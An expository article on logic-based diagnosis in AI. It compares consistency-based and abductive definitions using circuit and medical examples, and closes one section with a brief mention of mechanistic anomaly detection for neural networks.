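# Abductive and consistency-based diagnosis, and what it takes for a behavior to be explained

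## What does a diagnosis say about a system that misbehaves?

Logic-based diagnosis is a branch of artificial intelligence that treats fault-finding as a problem in logic. It starts from a description of a system, such as an electronic circuit or a human body, and some facts about how the system has behaved. A diagnosis states what is wrong, for instance that a certain gate is broken or that the patient has influenza, and it must account for those facts. Researchers have used two standards for this. Consistency-based diagnosis requires only that the diagnosis not contradict the facts, while abductive diagnosis also requires that the facts follow from it.

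Working diagnostic programs came before the theory. Lucas (1997), in *Symbolic diagnosis and its formalisation*, counts diagnosis among the first uses of digital computers. MYCIN, a classic example, diagnosed septicaemia and meningitis using rules of thumb collected from experts. Reliable programs proved much harder to build than people had expected, and according to Lucas (1998), in *Analysis of notions of diagnosis*, researchers only then recognised how poorly they understood the principles. Formal work began around the mid-1980s.

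### The parts of a diagnostic problem

A diagnostic problem needs a system model, a description of the system's behavior from which one can derive predictions. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) built his from a finite list of components and a set of logical sentences about them. His running example is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. One sentence in its system model amounts to "if x is an AND gate and x is not abnormal, then the output of x is the logical 'and' of its two inputs." Other sentences specify which gate feeds which. Every sentence about gate behavior applies only to gates that are not abnormal, so the model doesn't specify what a broken gate will do. Reiter allowed sentences about known faults, but his theory doesn't require them.

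A medical system model usually has causes where the adder has components. In a small example from Lucas, influenza causes fever and an infection of the windpipe and bronchi, and that infection in turn causes a sore throat. In a patient with asthma it causes shortness of breath as well. Four rules hold all of this:

- influenza → fever
- influenza → tracheobronchitis
- tracheobronchitis → sore throat
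- tracheobronchitis and asthma → shortness of breath

The diagnostician supplies the hypothesis, which is a set of assumptions about which causes are present or how each component is working. For the adder, a hypothesis labels each of the five gates normal or abnormal; for the patient, it lists diseases. Theseider Dupré, in *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited*, uses finer labels, giving every component several mutually exclusive modes of behavior, typically one normal and several faulty. For example, an AND gate may be "stuck at 0", so that its output is 0 whatever its inputs are. Lucas points out that a hypothesis could in principle be a claim about mechanism, such as whether one process causes another, but that diagnostic systems invariably simplify it to a collection of defects, each present or absent.

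The remaining facts are about the particular case, and they are of two kinds. Suppose a technician gives the adder the inputs 1, 0 and 1. The sum is two, so the circuit should output 0 with a carry of 1, but it outputs 1 with a carry of 0. The two output digits are observations, facts about the system's behavior that a diagnosis has to deal with. The three input digits belong to the context, the conditions under which the technician made the observations. A diagnosis doesn't have to explain why the technician chose those inputs.

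Reiter put inputs and outputs together in one set, remarking that the distinction between them was a feature of digital circuits and many other artefacts but had no place in the general theory. Theseider Dupré does separate them. Poole showed in *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis* that the distinction affects how an observation should be written. If someone feeds the value 4 into the left side of a device and reads 16 on the right, the observation can be written as "4 on the left and 16 on the right". It can also be written as "if 4 on the left, then 16 on the right", on the ground that the 4 was supplied rather than observed. Poole found that consistency-based diagnosis needs the first form and abductive diagnosis the second. He also ran an informal survey on which form people thought more natural. The results were inconclusive, except that everyone denied that the opposing view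 was sensible. His simplest explanation of the disagreement is that both methods need the input as a given fact, which a separate context provides.

### Consistent with the output, or enough to derive it

Poole's smallest example is a single inverter, a gate that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A technician applies a 1 to the input and reads a 1 at the output. The input is the context, the output is the observation, and the system model is one sentence: if the inverter is normal, its output is the opposite of its input.

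The first hypothesis is that the inverter is normal. With an input of 1, the system model yields an output of 0, but the technician read 1. This contradiction rules out the hypothesis.

The hypothesis that the inverter is abnormal is consistent with the observation. Sentences are consistent when they can all be true together, as they are here if the inverter is broken, a 1 goes in and a 1 comes out. Entailment is stricter. Premises entail a sentence when it is true in every possible state of affairs where the premises are true. "Abnormal" does not entail the observation, because the only sentence in the system model applies to normal inverters and leaves the output of a broken one open. A broken inverter that happens to put out 0 on this occasion also satisfies the system model, the context and the hypothesis. A hypothesis covers an observation when it entails it, given the system model and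 the context, so "abnormal" does not cover this observation.

The output does follow under a stronger definition of "abnormal", which says that the inverter produces the wrong value in this particular case. The right value is 0 and a digital line carries only 0 or 1, so the wrong value must be 1.

| Hypothesis about the inverter | Possible outputs on input 1 | Consistent with output 1? | Covers output 1? |
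|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | no | no |
| Abnormal, with no statement of what that leads to | 0 or 1 | yes | no |
| Abnormal, meaning wrong in this case | 1 | yes | yes |

The technician's reading and the inverter's correct behavior are the same in every row. The second and third rows differ only in what "abnormal" implies.

### Two meanings of "normal"

Poole found that those two rows reflect two meanings of "normal" that the literature had used side by side. Under the first, which he attributes to de Kleer and Williams, a component is normal if it always works correctly. No run of right answers can then establish that a component is normal, since it may fail on the next trial. Knowing that a component is abnormal doesn't let anyone predict the result of a given trial either, because a component that fails intermittently also sometimes succeeds. The second meaning is local, so a component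 is normal in a given case if it gives the right answer in that case. Each hypothesis is then labeled with the case it is about, and "abnormal" has a definite consequence in that case.

A technician applies a 1 to the first of two inverters in series and reads a 1 from the second, as expected if both work. The conclusion depends on the meaning of "normal." If it means always correct, nothing follows about either inverter. If it means correct this time, the inverters are either both normal or both abnormal, because a single wrong answer would have made the final output 0, whereas two wrong answers cancel.

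No contradiction arises here, so a consistency-based method reports the empty diagnosis, in which no component is abnormal. This follows from Reiter's principle of parsimony, which admits only minimal sets of faulty components, those from which one can drop nothing. He used it to rule out answers such as declaring all five gates of the adder broken, which would also have removed the contradiction there. For the two inverters, the smallest set is the empty one. The meaning of this empty diagnosis depends on the meaning of "normal". Poole explains that if "normal" means "always correct", the diagnosis leaves open that any component might be faulty, so the true state of the circuit is sure to be among the possibilities. If "normal" means "correct this time", the diagnosis amounts to the claim that both inverters gave the right answer, and only parsimony supports that claim. The diagnosis would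 be false if the inverters had made two cancelling errors.

Each meaning is useful for a different purpose. A repairer deciding which part to replace wants to know whether a component can be trusted in future. Someone explaining one particular output needs the local meaning, which Poole concludes is necessary for abductive diagnosis.

### How a new observation overturns a diagnosis

Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of sentences still follows after someone adds more sentences to it (Jackson 1989, *Applications of nonmonotonic logic to diagnosis*). Diagnosis is nonmonotonic because some of its premises are assumptions, such as "this gate is normal", which people hold for lack of evidence against them and have to withdraw when that evidence turns up.

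The inverter is again the simplest example. On the first trial it receives 0 and outputs 1, and the technician assumes it is normal. On the second it receives 1 and again outputs 1. This refutes the assumption only if "normal" means always correct. Under the local meaning, the technician's judgment still stands because it applied only to the first trial.

The local meaning offers no general protection, though, because a further measurement within the same case can do just as much damage. Reiter showed this with a device of three multipliers and two adders that was already a standard example in the field. Each multiplier receives 3 and 2 and should put out 6. The first adder sums the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, the second sums those of multipliers 2 and 3, and both should show 12. The second does, but the first shows 10. Four minimal diagnoses fit:

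- Multiplier 1 is faulty and puts out 4.
- Adder 1 is faulty.
- Multipliers 2 and 3 are both faulty, putting out 4 and 8, and their errors cancel in the second adder.
- Multiplier 2 and adder 2 are both faulty. The multiplier puts out 4 and the adder hides the error.

The two single-fault diagnoses predict that a probe on multiplier 2 will read 6, and the two double-fault diagnoses predict 4. A reading of 5 would rule out all four. Multiplier 2 must then be faulty, but that fault alone doesn't explain the outputs. If multiplier 1 and adder 1 both worked, the first adder would show 6 + 5 = 11, but it shows 10, so at least one of them must be faulty too. If multiplier 3 and adder 2 both worked, the second adder would show 5 + 6 = 11, but it shows 12, so at least one of those must also be faulty. This gives four new diagnoses, each with three faulty components.

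Reiter proved a rule for this growth. Suppose every current diagnosis predicts whether a certain statement is true, and a measurement then shows that it is. Any new diagnosis will contain all the faulty components of some refuted diagnosis and at least one more. A diagnostician therefore cannot in general list the diagnoses at the start and cross them off one by one. This does work for single faults, because in a system known to be faulty, the single-fault diagnoses that remain after such a measurement are exactly the earlier ones that predicted its result.

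A medical diagnosis may also have to be revised when a new symptom appears. Under the four rules about influenza, the hypothesis "influenza" explains a fever and a sore throat. If the patient then becomes short of breath, influenza doesn't explain that symptom, and a doctor who wants to explain all three has to add asthma.

### Where the two traditions came from

The consistency-based tradition grew out of troubleshooting electronic circuits. Davis and Hamscher's 1988 survey, *Model-Based Reasoning*, starts from the observation that it helps to know how a thing should work when finding out why it has stopped working. Reiter traces the approach to de Kleer's 1976 work on circuits and to Genesereth's DART, a program that represented the design of a digital device in logic and used a theorem prover to find suspect components. According to Jackson, DART relied on the strong assumptions that the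 connections are sound, there is only one fault, and faults do not come and go during the diagnosis. Describing correct behavior was also practical because, as Lucas observes, nobody has any experience of how a device fails when it has just left the factory.

Doctors, by contrast, know a good deal about what diseases do. *On the Mechanization of Abductive Logic* (Pople, 1973) took the word "abduction" from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Whereas deduction goes from a rule and a case to a fact, abduction goes from a fact and a rule back to a case that would account for the fact. If tuberculosis causes bumps and Mr. Jones has bumps, then perhaps Mr. Jones has tuberculosis. Pople's procedure looks for one hypothesis that explains several symptoms at once. Given chills and pain in the upper right abdomen, it infers that an inflammatory process could cause the chills and that a process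 in an organ located there could cause the pain. It merges the two into a single unknown process and arrives at a liver abscess. It then uses this hypothesis to predict jaundice, which a doctor can check for, and the result goes into the next round. *DIALOG* (Pople, 1975) reported a program with a database of about half the major diseases of internal medicine.

The division between the two fields is not clean. Lucas notes that diagnosis in neurology relies mainly on anatomy and descriptions of normal function. The kind of knowledge available matters more than the field. If a model describes only how a system works correctly, assuming that a part is broken implies nothing about what will be observed, so a diagnostician can require only that a diagnosis be consistent with the observations. With rules that run from diseases to symptoms, a diagnostician can also require that the diagnosis imply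 the observed symptoms.

The question has recently come up again in work on neural networks. A network's users can often check whether an output is correct, but they cannot reliably tell whether normal or anomalous internal mechanisms produced it, as Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) note in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed finding an explanation of a network's usual behavior and then testing whether it still applies to the output on a new input. Any such test needs a standard for when an explanation accounts for an output.

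## What separates an observation that is explained from one that is merely not contradicted?

The observation is a premise in consistency-based diagnosis, alongside the system model, and the conclusion in abductive diagnosis.

### Diagnosis as the removal of a contradiction

Reiter's definition needs only a few symbols. SD stands for the system model, COMPONENTS for the list of parts, and OBS for the sentences that record the observations, with the context among them. AB(c) means that component c is abnormal and ¬AB(c) that it is normal. A diagnosis is a set of components, Δ, that makes this collection of sentences consistent:

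SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) for every c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) for every other c in COMPONENTS}

The sign ∪ means the union of sets of sentences. By the principle of parsimony, Δ must also be minimal. It follows that a diagnosis exists exactly when SD and OBS are consistent with each other without any assumptions about the components.

*Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1990) gives the example of two inverters, A and B, in series, with an input of 0 and a final output of 1. If A is normal, the wire between them carries a 1, and if B is normal too, the final output is 0. The observed output is 1, so A and B cannot both be normal.

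| Hypothesis | Final outputs it allows | Consistent with output 1? | Diagnosis for Reiter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 0 | no | no |
| Only A abnormal | 0 or 1 | yes | yes |
| Only B abnormal | 0 or 1 | yes | yes |
| Both abnormal | 0 or 1 | yes | no, since it isn't minimal |

Reiter calls {A, B} a conflict set, or conflict, meaning a set of components that cannot all be normal given SD and OBS. Neither inverter is a conflict by itself, because either one may be working if the other is not.

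Conflicts give a second way to characterize diagnoses. A hypothesis that treats every member of some conflict as normal contradicts the observations, so a set of faulty components must include at least one member of every conflict. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that do so, which he calls minimal hitting sets. The inverters have one minimal conflict, {A, B}, so the diagnoses are {A} and {B}.

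In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, de Kleer and Williams (1987) independently arrived at the same characterization, using the device of three multipliers and two adders. Its first adder shows 10 where it should show 12. The expected 12 depends on multipliers 1 and 2 and adder 1 all working, so those three form a conflict. With more than one conflict, the faults can combine in less obvious ways.

The second adder correctly shows 12, but this reading produces another conflict. Suppose multipliers 1 and 3 and both adders work. Multiplier 1 then outputs 6, so multiplier 2 must have output 4 for the first adder to show 10. Multiplier 3 outputs 6, so the second adder should show 4 + 6 = 10. It shows 12, so those four components cannot all be normal. Multiplier 1 and adder 1 belong to both conflicts, so each is a diagnosis by itself. Multiplier 2 belongs only to the first conflict, so it forms a diagnosis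 when paired with either multiplier 3 or adder 2, which belong to the second. These are the four diagnoses Reiter found for the device.

Reiter also gave an algorithm that obtains conflicts one at a time from a theorem prover and builds the hitting sets in a tree. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson found that his description could miss some diagnoses, and they published a corrected version. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux, 2023) generalized Reiter's theory, and the researchers' programs outperformed algorithms designed specifically for discrete event systems, which move between separate states.

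### What a restored consistency leaves open

Reiter described his diagnoses as explaining the discrepancy between observed and correct behavior. But the consistent hypotheses in the table above, such as a single inverter being abnormal, do not cover the reading.

Lucas finds consistency-based diagnosis rather crude. On his reading, it removes the suspect components from the system model and checks that whatever the model still predicts, if anything, doesn't contradict the observations. He gives the example of a full adder with one wrong output and one right one. Declaring a certain gate abnormal restores consistency, but the model then no longer predicts the output that was right. In another example, the model of an electrical device includes its plug. Unplugging the device in the model removes every prediction, and with it every contradiction. The plug then counts as a diagnosis, which is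 absurd if the device was running, however badly, when someone observed it. Kurt Konolige called such diagnoses "excuses".

The plug example depends on a gap in the system model. Adding a rule that a device with a faulty plug shows no output would eliminate the faulty plug as a hypothesis, because it would then contradict the observation. But the rule wouldn't turn the remaining consistent hypotheses into explanations.

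*A Formal Analysis of Diagnosis and Diagnostic Reasoning* (Weber and Provijn, 1999) calls a diagnosis that only restores consistency "non-explanatory". It uses a circuit with three gates. The first is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. It receives 1 and 0, and passes its output to an AND gate and a second XOR gate, each of which has a 1 on its other input. If all three gates work, the AND gate outputs 1 and the second XOR gate outputs 0. The observed outputs are 0 from the AND gate and 1 from the second XOR gate.

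The non-explanatory diagnosis is "the first gate is not an XOR gate". This restores consistency but doesn't specify what the gate outputs when its inputs are a 1 and a 0. A gate with two inputs has 16 possible behaviors, and eight of them give 0 for that pair. Any of those eight implies both readings, the 0 on the AND gate and the 1 on the second XOR gate. For example, the first gate would output the required 0 if it behaved as an AND gate. Weber and Provijn therefore count eight explanatory diagnoses where there was one non-explanatory diagnosis. Setting both inputs to the first gate to 1 can narrow them down. If the final readings stay the same, four of the eight remain.

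The kind of diagnosis a repairer needs depends on the repair. Knowing that an XOR gate isn't behaving as one is enough to replace it, but a repairer who wants to leave it in place and compensate elsewhere in the circuit has to know how it behaves instead.

### Diagnosis as derivation

Luca Console, Daniele Theseider Dupré and Pietro Torasso developed the best-known logical definition of abductive diagnosis. In Lucas's restatement, a hypothesis H draws on a fixed list of possible causes, and OBS contains the findings that are present. A further set, N, contains a denial of every finding that is absent, such as "no chills". H is a solution if it meets two conditions:

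- **Covering:** SD ∪ H ⊨ o, for every finding o in OBS.
- **Consistency:** SD ∪ H ∪ N is consistent.

The sign ⊨ means "entails". Any context goes on the left of the sign, with the system description (SD). The hypothesis, taken with SD and any context, must entail the findings that are present, while absent findings need only be consistent with it. A diagnostician may also choose to require entailment for only some of the present findings.

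The fixed list of causes is essential because every sentence entails itself. If "thirst" were an admissible hypothesis, it would cover a patient's thirst. Lucas points out that logical implication only partly matches causation. Both can be chained from one step to the next, but "fever → thirst" also yields "no thirst → no fever", and few people would say that a lack of thirst causes a lack of fever. The definition works because the modeler puts causes on the left of the arrows and effects on the right.

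Lucas illustrates the two conditions with a small model of influenza and sport:

- influenza → fever
- fever → thirst
- influenza and α₂ → muscle pain
- sport → muscle pain
- fever and α₁ → chills

In this example, influenza always causes fever, and fever always causes thirst. Influenza may also cause muscle pain, and fever may cause chills. The symbols α₁ and α₂ mark these two weaker links. A patient has thirst and muscle pain but no chills.

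The hypothesis that the patient has no disorder passes the consistency test, because all the rules lead from causes to effects and none of them excludes thirst in a person without fever. But it entails neither the thirst nor the muscle pain, so it explains neither.

| Hypothesis | Consistent with "no chills"? | Covers thirst? | Covers muscle pain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disorder | yes | no | no |
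| Influenza | yes | yes | no |
| Sport | yes | no | yes |
| Influenza and sport | yes | yes | yes |
| Influenza and α₂ | yes | yes | yes |
| Influenza, α₁ and α₂ | no, it entails chills | yes | yes |

Influenza with sport covers both findings. Thirst follows from fever, which follows from influenza, and muscle pain follows from sport. Influenza with α₂ also covers both.

The hypotheses in this model are built from five possible assumptions, which have 32 combinations: influenza, fever, sport, α₁ and α₂. Twelve combinations entail chills and fail the consistency condition. Only eight of the remaining 20 cover both findings. Lucas lists seven of these, leaving out the combination of fever, sport and α₂, in which α₂ has no effect because the patient isn't assumed to have influenza.

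Some of the seven solutions assume fever directly, such as fever with sport, which accounts for thirst and muscle pain but gives no cause for the fever. The original theory avoided this by allowing only initial causes, meaning causes that are not the effect of any rule. The solutions that remain under this restriction are influenza with α₂, influenza with sport, and influenza with both.

The consistency condition depends on which findings the diagnostician treats as absent. Another of Lucas's examples has three rules: influenza causes a cough, influenza causes fever, and a pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung) causes a low oxygen level in the blood. A patient has fever and low oxygen, and there is no record of a cough. In one version of the theory, any finding not on record counts as absent. Influenza is then impossible because it would have caused a cough, and an embolism alone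 would not account for the fever, so the patient has no diagnosis. A later version treats a finding as absent only if someone checked for findings of that type. If nobody asked about symptoms, the cough is unknown, and influenza with an embolism becomes a diagnosis. That diagnosis also predicts a cough, which the doctor can ask about.

### The direction of the inference

Poole put both kinds of diagnosis into a single framework, Theorist, which makes the difference between them easy to see. The user supplies facts and possible hypotheses. A scenario consists of the facts plus any selection of hypotheses that is consistent with them. An explanation of a statement is a scenario that entails it. If no other hypothesis can be added to a scenario without a contradiction, the set of everything that follows from it is an extension.

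For abductive diagnosis, the facts are the system model, and the possible hypotheses cover both normal and faulty behavior. A diagnosis is a minimal explanation of the observations. Lucas ran the influenza case through an implementation of Theorist, entering "no chills" as a constraint and asking for an explanation of thirst and muscle pain. The program returned four answers:

- influenza and α₂
- influenza and sport
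- fever and sport
- fever, influenza and α₂

It found fewer than the seven solutions because it explains each finding only once.

Consistency-based diagnosis adds the observations to the facts and allows only hypotheses that components are normal. A diagnosis is the set of abnormalities in an extension. For the two inverters, the facts include the input of 0 and the output of 1. If we first add "A is normal", adding "B is normal" would cause a contradiction, so B is abnormal. If we start with B instead, A is abnormal. There are therefore two extensions, which contain Reiter's two diagnoses.

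Poole sums up the difference as one of direction. An abductive diagnosis entails the observations, whereas in the consistency-based approach the observations entail the disjunction of the diagnoses, meaning that at least one of them holds. The readings from the two inverters entail that A or B is abnormal, and those from the larger device entail that at least one of its four diagnoses holds. Neither entailment can be reversed. The output of 1 does not follow from "A is abnormal", and influenza does not follow from thirst and muscle pain, because the rules allow those findings to occur for other reasons or for none.

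If the system model and readings are correct, a technician can be certain that the faulty components include all those in at least one consistency-based diagnosis. To pick out a particular diagnosis, the technician has to assume that all components outside it are normal. Reiter proved that the model, the observations and this assumption together imply that every component in the diagnosis is abnormal. An abductive diagnosis does not provide this certainty about what is wrong, but a doctor can derive the patient's symptoms from it.

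The contrast also shows why "no disorder" is an uninformative answer for the patient with influenza. Thirst and muscle pain do not conflict with any assumption that a disorder is absent, so the empty set is the only minimal consistency-based diagnosis under these rules, and the disjunction that the findings entail has no content.

### Assumption literals and the price of an explanation

Many causal links are irregular. Influenza often causes muscle pain, but not always, because the outcome depends on conditions missing from the system model. Logical entailment cannot express "often". The rule "influenza → muscle pain" would imply that every patient with influenza has muscle pain, but without any rule linking the two, influenza could never explain the pain.

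Console and Torasso solved this by adding what they call an incompleteness-assumption literal, or assumption literal, to the left side of such a rule. The literal α₂ stands for whatever further conditions influenza needs to cause muscle pain. Assuming α₂ means assuming that those conditions hold in this patient, and the pain then follows by ordinary logic. Without that assumption, the rule cannot be used to infer the pain.

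The influenza model needs such literals. Without α₁, fever would always cause chills. The patient has no chills, so they could have neither fever nor influenza, and the model contains no other cause of thirst. No hypothesis would then meet both conditions.

One may object that assumption literals make explanation too easy. The only evidence for α₂ in this patient is the muscle pain that it helps to explain. A doctor who saw influenza without muscle pain would leave α₂ out, and one who saw chills would add α₁. Influenza can therefore accompany any combination of chills and muscle pain, and for each combination some choice of literals lets the hypothesis cover every finding that is present. Yet influenza by itself predicts neither symptom, just as an "abnormal" inverter predicts no output if the system model does not specify one. In both cases the diagnostician obtains the entailment by adding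 an assumption about this one occasion, chosen after seeing the result.

This makes a finding easier to explain, but only within limits. The literal α₂ connects influenza only to muscle pain, so no choice of literals lets influenza cover a rash. The links without literals also remain strict. Under this model, everyone with influenza is thirsty, so a patient who isn't thirsty cannot have it. The seriousness of the objection therefore depends on the proportion of rules that carry a literal. If every rule has its own, an absent finding can never count against a disorder, since the diagnostician can always leave out the literal that would have produced it.

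The way a diagnosis is reported can also hide its assumptions. In Lucas's version, a diagnosis is a solution without its assumption literals. "Influenza and α₂" is then reported as "influenza", although influenza alone doesn't entail the muscle pain.

### Set covering

James Reggia, Yun Peng and their colleagues developed a theory of diagnosis in which every causal link is of the "may cause" kind. It uses sets instead of logical rules. For each disorder d, the diagnostician lists the findings that d can cause, and this list is e({d}). The effects of several disorders are simply their lists combined. A set of disorders D is a diagnosis, or cover, if

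e(D) ⊇ OBS

which means that every observed finding is on the list of at least one disorder in D.

In Lucas's example, influenza can cause cough, fever and sneezing, a common cold can cause cough and sneezing, and pneumonia can cause fever and shortness of breath. For a patient with a cough and a fever, influenza is a cover. A cold together with pneumonia is also a cover, because the cold accounts for the cough and the pneumonia for the fever. Adding any of the remaining disorders to either one gives another cover. Pneumonia is admissible even though the patient isn't short of breath, because it can cause that symptom but doesn't have to.

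One can translate any set-covering problem into abductive diagnosis by writing a rule "d and α → o" for each linked disorder d and finding o, with a separate assumption literal α for each pair. Lucas notes that the two theories then give the same diagnoses. Set covering is thus a restricted form of abduction in which every link has an assumption literal.

Under this restriction, the effects of several disorders are only their separate effects combined, so the theory cannot represent causes that interact. It cannot express the earlier rule that tracheobronchitis causes shortness of breath only in a patient with asthma, or represent a disorder that suppresses the effect of another. For example, pulmonary infection causes fever, but Lucas observes that patients who also have Cushing's disease, a hormonal disorder, usually have none. Standard logical abduction also has trouble with this case,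 because adding an assumption to a hypothesis never removes any of its consequences.

Peng and Reggia's theory assumes that every finding has at least one possible cause. Every set of findings therefore has a cover, because the set of all disorders covers every finding. Lucas calls this the explanation existence theorem. Since a cover always exists, its existence tests nothing, and choosing a diagnosis requires further criteria, most commonly minimality.

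### What minimality contributes

When a system model describes only normal behavior, calling another component abnormal removes predictions and never creates a contradiction, so any set of components that contains a consistency-based diagnosis also passes the consistency test. Only minimality excludes these larger sets. The minimal diagnoses compactly describe all the others, and de Kleer and Williams relied on this to keep their search manageable, since the number of possible fault combinations doubles with every added component.

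The minimal diagnoses no longer describe all the diagnoses if the system model restricts how components can fail. De Kleer and colleagues show this with the same two inverters. Suppose a broken inverter is either stuck at 0 or shorted, in which case it passes its input through unchanged. The input is again 0 and the final output 1. If B is broken, its output of 1 means it must be shorted and must have received a 1 from A. But A's input is 0, so either fault would make it output 0. A must therefore be working. {A} and {B} are still the minimal diagnoses, but {A, B} is no longer consistent with the observations.

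They prove that the minimal diagnoses describe all the others only when every minimal conflict has the form "at least one of these components is abnormal". Here the model and the readings also entail that at least one of the inverters is normal. They propose using kernel diagnoses instead, which specify the state of only the components that matter. Without the fault descriptions, "A is abnormal" is a kernel diagnosis that leaves the state of B open. Adding the fault descriptions changes it to "A is abnormal and B is normal". The paper, which Reiter co-wrote, also drops minimality from the definition of a diagnosis and treats minimal diagnoses as a special case.

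Minimality plays a smaller role in abductive diagnosis, because the covering condition already forces some causes into the hypothesis. Minimality then removes the causes that the cover doesn't need. In the influenza case, it eliminates the combination of influenza, sport and α₂, since either α₂ or sport can be dropped and the muscle pain still follows. If only initial causes are admissible, this leaves influenza with α₂ and influenza with sport. For the same patient under the consistency-based standard, the same preference for fewer assumptions yields "no disorder". Minimality can select among explanations, but some other condition has to require that there be one.

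"Minimal" has two meanings. For Reiter, a set of disorders is minimal if no member can be dropped. Reggia and his colleagues at first asked for the smallest number of disorders. For the patient with a cough and fever, that number is one, so influenza is the only answer, whereas Reiter's definition also keeps the combination of a cold and pneumonia. Reiter objected that counting discards plausible diagnoses. The full adder that puts out two wrong digits has one single-fault diagnosis and two double-fault diagnoses, and counting would miss both double-fault diagnoses. According to Reiter, Reggia's group independently came to the same view. Weber and Provijn nevertheless require the smallest number. Lucas considers counting suitable where combinations of disorders are unlikely, as they generally are in medicine. Knowledge of the field can work better than either rule. Lucas cites a program for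 diagnosing brain lesions whose accuracy improved considerably once it took account of which brain regions adjoin one another.

The assumption literals complicate the comparison. "Influenza and α₂" and "influenza and sport" each contain something that the other lacks, so both are minimal. Once the literals are removed, "influenza" is a proper part of "influenza and sport", and sport looks superfluous, but only because the comparison no longer counts α₂, which influenza needs to explain the observation without sport.

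One way to correct this is to give every assumption a cost. Lucas describes work by Eugene Charniak and Solomon Shimony, who interpret the cost of an assumption as the negative logarithm of its probability, so that the hypothesis with the lowest total cost is also the most probable. If most people with influenza have muscle pain, the assumption α₂ has a low cost. If few do, and the patient plays football every week, influenza with sport may have the lower total cost.

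## Can a diagnosis explain some observations and merely fit the rest?

A doctor will want a diagnosis to explain a patient's thirst and muscle pain, but may see no need for it to explain the absence of chills. Under the abductive definition, a diagnosis already needs only to be consistent with absent findings. Console and Torasso (1991), in *A spectrum of logical definitions of model-based diagnosis*, let the diagnostician choose which observations a diagnosis must explain and which it must only be consistent with. Their framework combines the abductive and consistency-based standards, and it captures most of the logical definitions of diagnosis that other researchers had recently proposed.

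### The covering set

In the restatement by Theseider Dupré, the diagnostician picks a covering set, OBS+, from the set OBS of all observations. If CXT stands for the context, a hypothesis H is a diagnosis when it meets two conditions:

1. SD ∪ CXT ∪ H ∪ OBS is consistent.
2. SD ∪ CXT ∪ H ⊨ o, for every observation o in OBS+.

If OBS+ is empty, the second condition holds trivially and the definition reduces to consistency-based diagnosis. If OBS+ contains every observation, the definition becomes abductive diagnosis. Any other choice of OBS+ gives a diagnosis that explains some observations and is merely consistent with the rest.

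The rules about influenza specify when chills occur but never when they don't, so no hypothesis entails "no chills". If "no chills" counts as an observation like any other, the patient has no diagnosis at the abductive end, where OBS+ contains every observation. Strictly speaking, the usual abductive definition is therefore already an intermediate choice for this patient.

The patient's case is small enough to check every hypothesis. Fever is an effect of influenza, so a doctor who accepts only initial causes has four possible assumptions: influenza, sport, α₁ (which lets fever cause chills) and α₂ (which lets influenza cause muscle pain). Of their 16 combinations, the four that contain both influenza and α₁ entail chills, which the patient doesn't have. The other 12 are consistent with everything observed, because no rule excludes thirst or muscle pain.

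| Disorders assumed | Assumption literals | Number of hypotheses | Covers thirst? | Covers muscle pain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 4 | no | no |
| Sport | any | 4 | no | yes |
| Influenza | none | 1 | yes | no |
| Influenza | α₂ | 1 | yes | yes |
| Influenza and sport | none, or α₂ | 2 | yes | yes |

The number of diagnoses for each covering set follows by adding up the rows. The last column below lists the minimal diagnoses.

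| Covering set | Number of diagnoses | Minimal diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12 | no assumptions |
| Muscle pain | 7 | sport; influenza and α₂ |
| Thirst | 4 | influenza |
| Thirst and muscle pain | 3 | influenza and α₂; influenza and sport |

Three diagnoses cover both findings: influenza with α₂, influenza with sport, and influenza with both α₂ and sport. These are the abductive solutions already found for initial causes.

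Thirst narrows the diagnosis more than muscle pain does. Influenza is the only possible initial cause of thirst in this model, so any hypothesis that covers thirst must include influenza. Muscle pain can come from sport or influenza, and four of the seven hypotheses that cover it don't include influenza.

If a report leaves out the assumption literals, the four diagnoses that cover thirst appear as just two, "influenza" and "influenza and sport". The three that also cover muscle pain appear as the same two, so a reader cannot tell whether the doctor required an explanation of the pain.

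### Why a larger covering set can only remove diagnoses

Console and Torasso compare the definitions in their spectrum by how restrictive they are. Adding an observation to OBS+ leaves the first condition unchanged and adds an entailment to the second, so every diagnosis under the larger OBS+ is also a diagnosis under the smaller one.

The same reasoning shows that we can combine covering sets by intersecting them. A hypothesis covers thirst and muscle pain exactly when it is among both the four that cover thirst and the seven that cover muscle pain. Of the four, only the one that assumes influenza and nothing else fails to cover muscle pain, so three cover both.

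The spectrum is a branching order rather than a single line. Requiring a diagnosis to cover thirst leaves fewer diagnoses than requiring it to cover muscle pain, yet neither requirement is strictly stronger than the other. "Influenza" alone meets only the thirst requirement, and "sport" meets only the muscle pain requirement. We can be certain in advance which of two requirements will be more restrictive only when one covering set contains the other.

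Minimal diagnoses do not follow this ordering. When no findings have to be covered, the only minimal diagnosis is that the patient has no disorder. When both findings have to be covered, there are two minimal diagnoses, and neither was minimal before. "Influenza and sport" is minimal only when both have to be covered, since sport alone covers the pain and influenza alone covers the thirst.

A diagnostic program therefore has to apply the covering condition before it looks for minimal hypotheses. If it first selected the minimal consistent hypothesis for this patient, it would keep only "no disorder". It would then discard that hypothesis because it covers neither finding, and report no diagnosis, although three exist.

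### When to ask for an explanation

Console and Torasso relate the choice of covering set to how complete the system model is. According to Theseider Dupré, their guidelines depend on whether the model contains all possible explanations for the observations. He calls this property backward completeness because it concerns reasoning from effects back to their causes.

If the model lists every cause of thirst, a thirsty patient must have at least one of those causes. The true hypothesis includes that cause, or something that leads to it, and so entails the thirst. Requiring the diagnosis to cover thirst therefore cannot eliminate the true hypothesis, but it does eliminate the eight consistent hypotheses that do not include influenza.

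But thirst has causes that this model leaves out, such as untreated diabetes. A patient with untreated diabetes might also have muscle pain after a football match. The right hypothesis among those the model can express is then "sport", without influenza. It is consistent with both findings but doesn't cover the thirst. If the doctor requires thirst to follow from the diagnosis, every remaining hypothesis includes influenza, which this patient doesn't have.

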